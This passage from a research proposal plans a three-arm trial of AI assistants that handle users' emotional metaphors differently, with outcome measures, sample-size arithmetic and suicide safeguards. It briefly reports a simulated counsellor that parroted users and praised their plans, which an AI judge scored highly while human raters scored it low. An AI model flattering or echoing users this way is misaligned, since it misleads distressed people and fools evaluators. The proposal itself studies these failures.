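The figures are different statistics from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the raters. But they suggest giving raters a narrower question than "Is this an interpretation?" A rater could mark every idea in the reply that the user hasn't supplied, then say whether the reply presents it as true of the user. In "You're sitting in the dark", the rater would mark "sitting" and the implication that the user is inside the house. At least two people should do this separately, and the tester should publish how well they agreed before they discussed their differences.

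A model judge can help score large numbers of conversations, but it may miss faults that are obvious to people, and it could easily reward parroting. In one *StoryMI* conversation, the simulated counsellor answered message after message with "That sounds like" and some praise for the client's plan. Human raters scored the session 1 or 2 out of 5 on all six qualities, while the model judge scored it 4 or 5 on each.

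### A trial with real users

The tester invents a single hidden meaning for each simulated user, but a real user may mean two things at once or have no meaning in mind until they start talking. Only a trial with real people can show whether following their meaning helps them.

The comparison group determines what such a trial can show. Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, randomly assigned 254 adults to one session with a chatbot or a survey alone. After seven days, distress had fallen by 9.2 points in the chatbot group and 3.7 in the survey group. The difference was large (0.70 standard deviations), but it could have come from the chatbot's method, the attention participants received, or the 20 minutes they spent writing about the breakup. Menzel and colleagues call for comparisons with other active treatments.

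Their chatbot challenges the approach proposed here because it was designed to change what users thought the breakup meant. Its instructions required it to find a "limiting belief" and then help the user imagine other explanations. An assistant that follows the user's meaning might do less good than one that questions it.

The trial could therefore have three arms, all using the same model and the same safety procedure:

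1. An assistant that repeats the user's metaphor, asks about it and accepts corrections.
2. An assistant that offers a kinder meaning for the metaphor.
3. An assistant that leaves the metaphor alone and responds warmly in plain words.

Comparing the assistants with a waiting list could show whether talking to any of them is better than nothing. An experiment reported in *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025) compared chatting with GPT-4, chatting with a "Supportive Listener" and being on a waiting list, and measured anxiety and depression a week later. But a waiting list can't show which way of handling metaphor is best, and it leaves distressed people without help in the meantime.

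The comparison can include only people who use a metaphor. The researchers should identify them from their first message, before the assistant replies, because the assistant's style could affect who uses metaphors later. The researchers could find more participants by asking everyone to finish a sentence such as "My life is like...", but people may care less about a metaphor they produce on request than one they use unprompted.

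### What the trial should measure

The main outcome should be whether users felt understood, measured straight after the conversation. Roos, Postmes and Koudenburg (2023), in *Feeling heard*, developed an eight-item questionnaire that covers having a voice, attention, empathy, respect and common ground. They tested it in surveys of 194 and 1,000 people.

But users can feel heard without being understood correctly. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), a study of support after verbal harassment, people felt much more heard after reading replies from language models than from human experts (a difference of 0.82 standard deviations). If all three assistants write in that style, they may all score highly. Chi and colleagues also found that ordinary raters missed many replies that endorsed a user's view of events, which is a reason not to rely on users' approval alone.

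The researchers should therefore add a more specific task, such as asking each user to reread the conversation afterwards and mark any line where the assistant said something untrue about them or put words in their mouth. Users could also say in a sentence what their metaphor meant, and whether its meaning had changed since they first wrote it. A change isn't necessarily bad, since the user may have worked out what they meant. It is more worrying if the new meaning consists mainly of details the assistant supplied, which the researchers can check against the transcript.

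Distress should be the second outcome, measured before the conversation and again one week and one month after it. The one-month measurement is important because people often improve without the intervention. In Menzel and colleagues' trial, the gap between the groups shrank from 5.6 points after a week to 2.6 after a month, mainly because the people who had only filled in a survey had improved too.

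### How many people it would take

All three assistants would be reasonably good, so the differences between them will probably be small. Suppose the researchers want to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two arms. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. *Statistical primer* gives the values that correspond to those choices, 1.960 and 0.842. The number of people needed in each arm is then

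n = 2 × (1.960 + 0.842)² / 0.2² = 15.70 / 0.04 ≈ 393

*Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the same figure. Halving the difference would quadruple the number, to about 1,570. Detecting an effect of 0.70 would take only 33 people per arm, which is why comparing a chatbot with a survey takes far fewer people than comparing two chatbots.

Some people will also drop out. Menzel and colleagues lost 32.7% of their participants within a week. At that rate, researchers would have to enrol 584 people per arm to end up with 393, or 1,752 for three arms. If one person in four used a metaphor in their first message, researchers would need to recruit about 7,000 people. Comparing all three arms with one another would require even more, because each extra comparison adds another chance of a false positive.

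### Harms and safeguards

The researchers should decide before the trial what counts as harm. Harm should include new or worse suicidal thoughts, a marked rise in distress, and users leaving because they feel misread. People who leave rarely explain why, so the researchers will have to send a short question to everyone who stops partway through.

Even a trial of this size could miss rare harms. If none of the 393 people in an arm came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.8% (roughly 3 divided by 393, for 95% confidence), or 8,000 people in a million users.

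*User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026) describes basic safeguards in a study at a technology company. An ethics board reviewed the study, and participants gave informed consent. The researchers asked them to leave out identifying details, said they could skip any question or withdraw, and told them where to find support.

People who describe themselves as dark houses may be in more danger than stressed employees, so this trial needs further safeguards. The researchers should ask about suicide before the conversation and direct anyone in immediate danger to human help instead of enrolling them. During conversations, a trained person should be on call to read flagged messages and step in. An independent board should monitor harms in each arm and have the power to stop the trial. All three assistants must ask plainly about suicide when a user's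 words give them reason to, even if that interrupts the style of reply under test.
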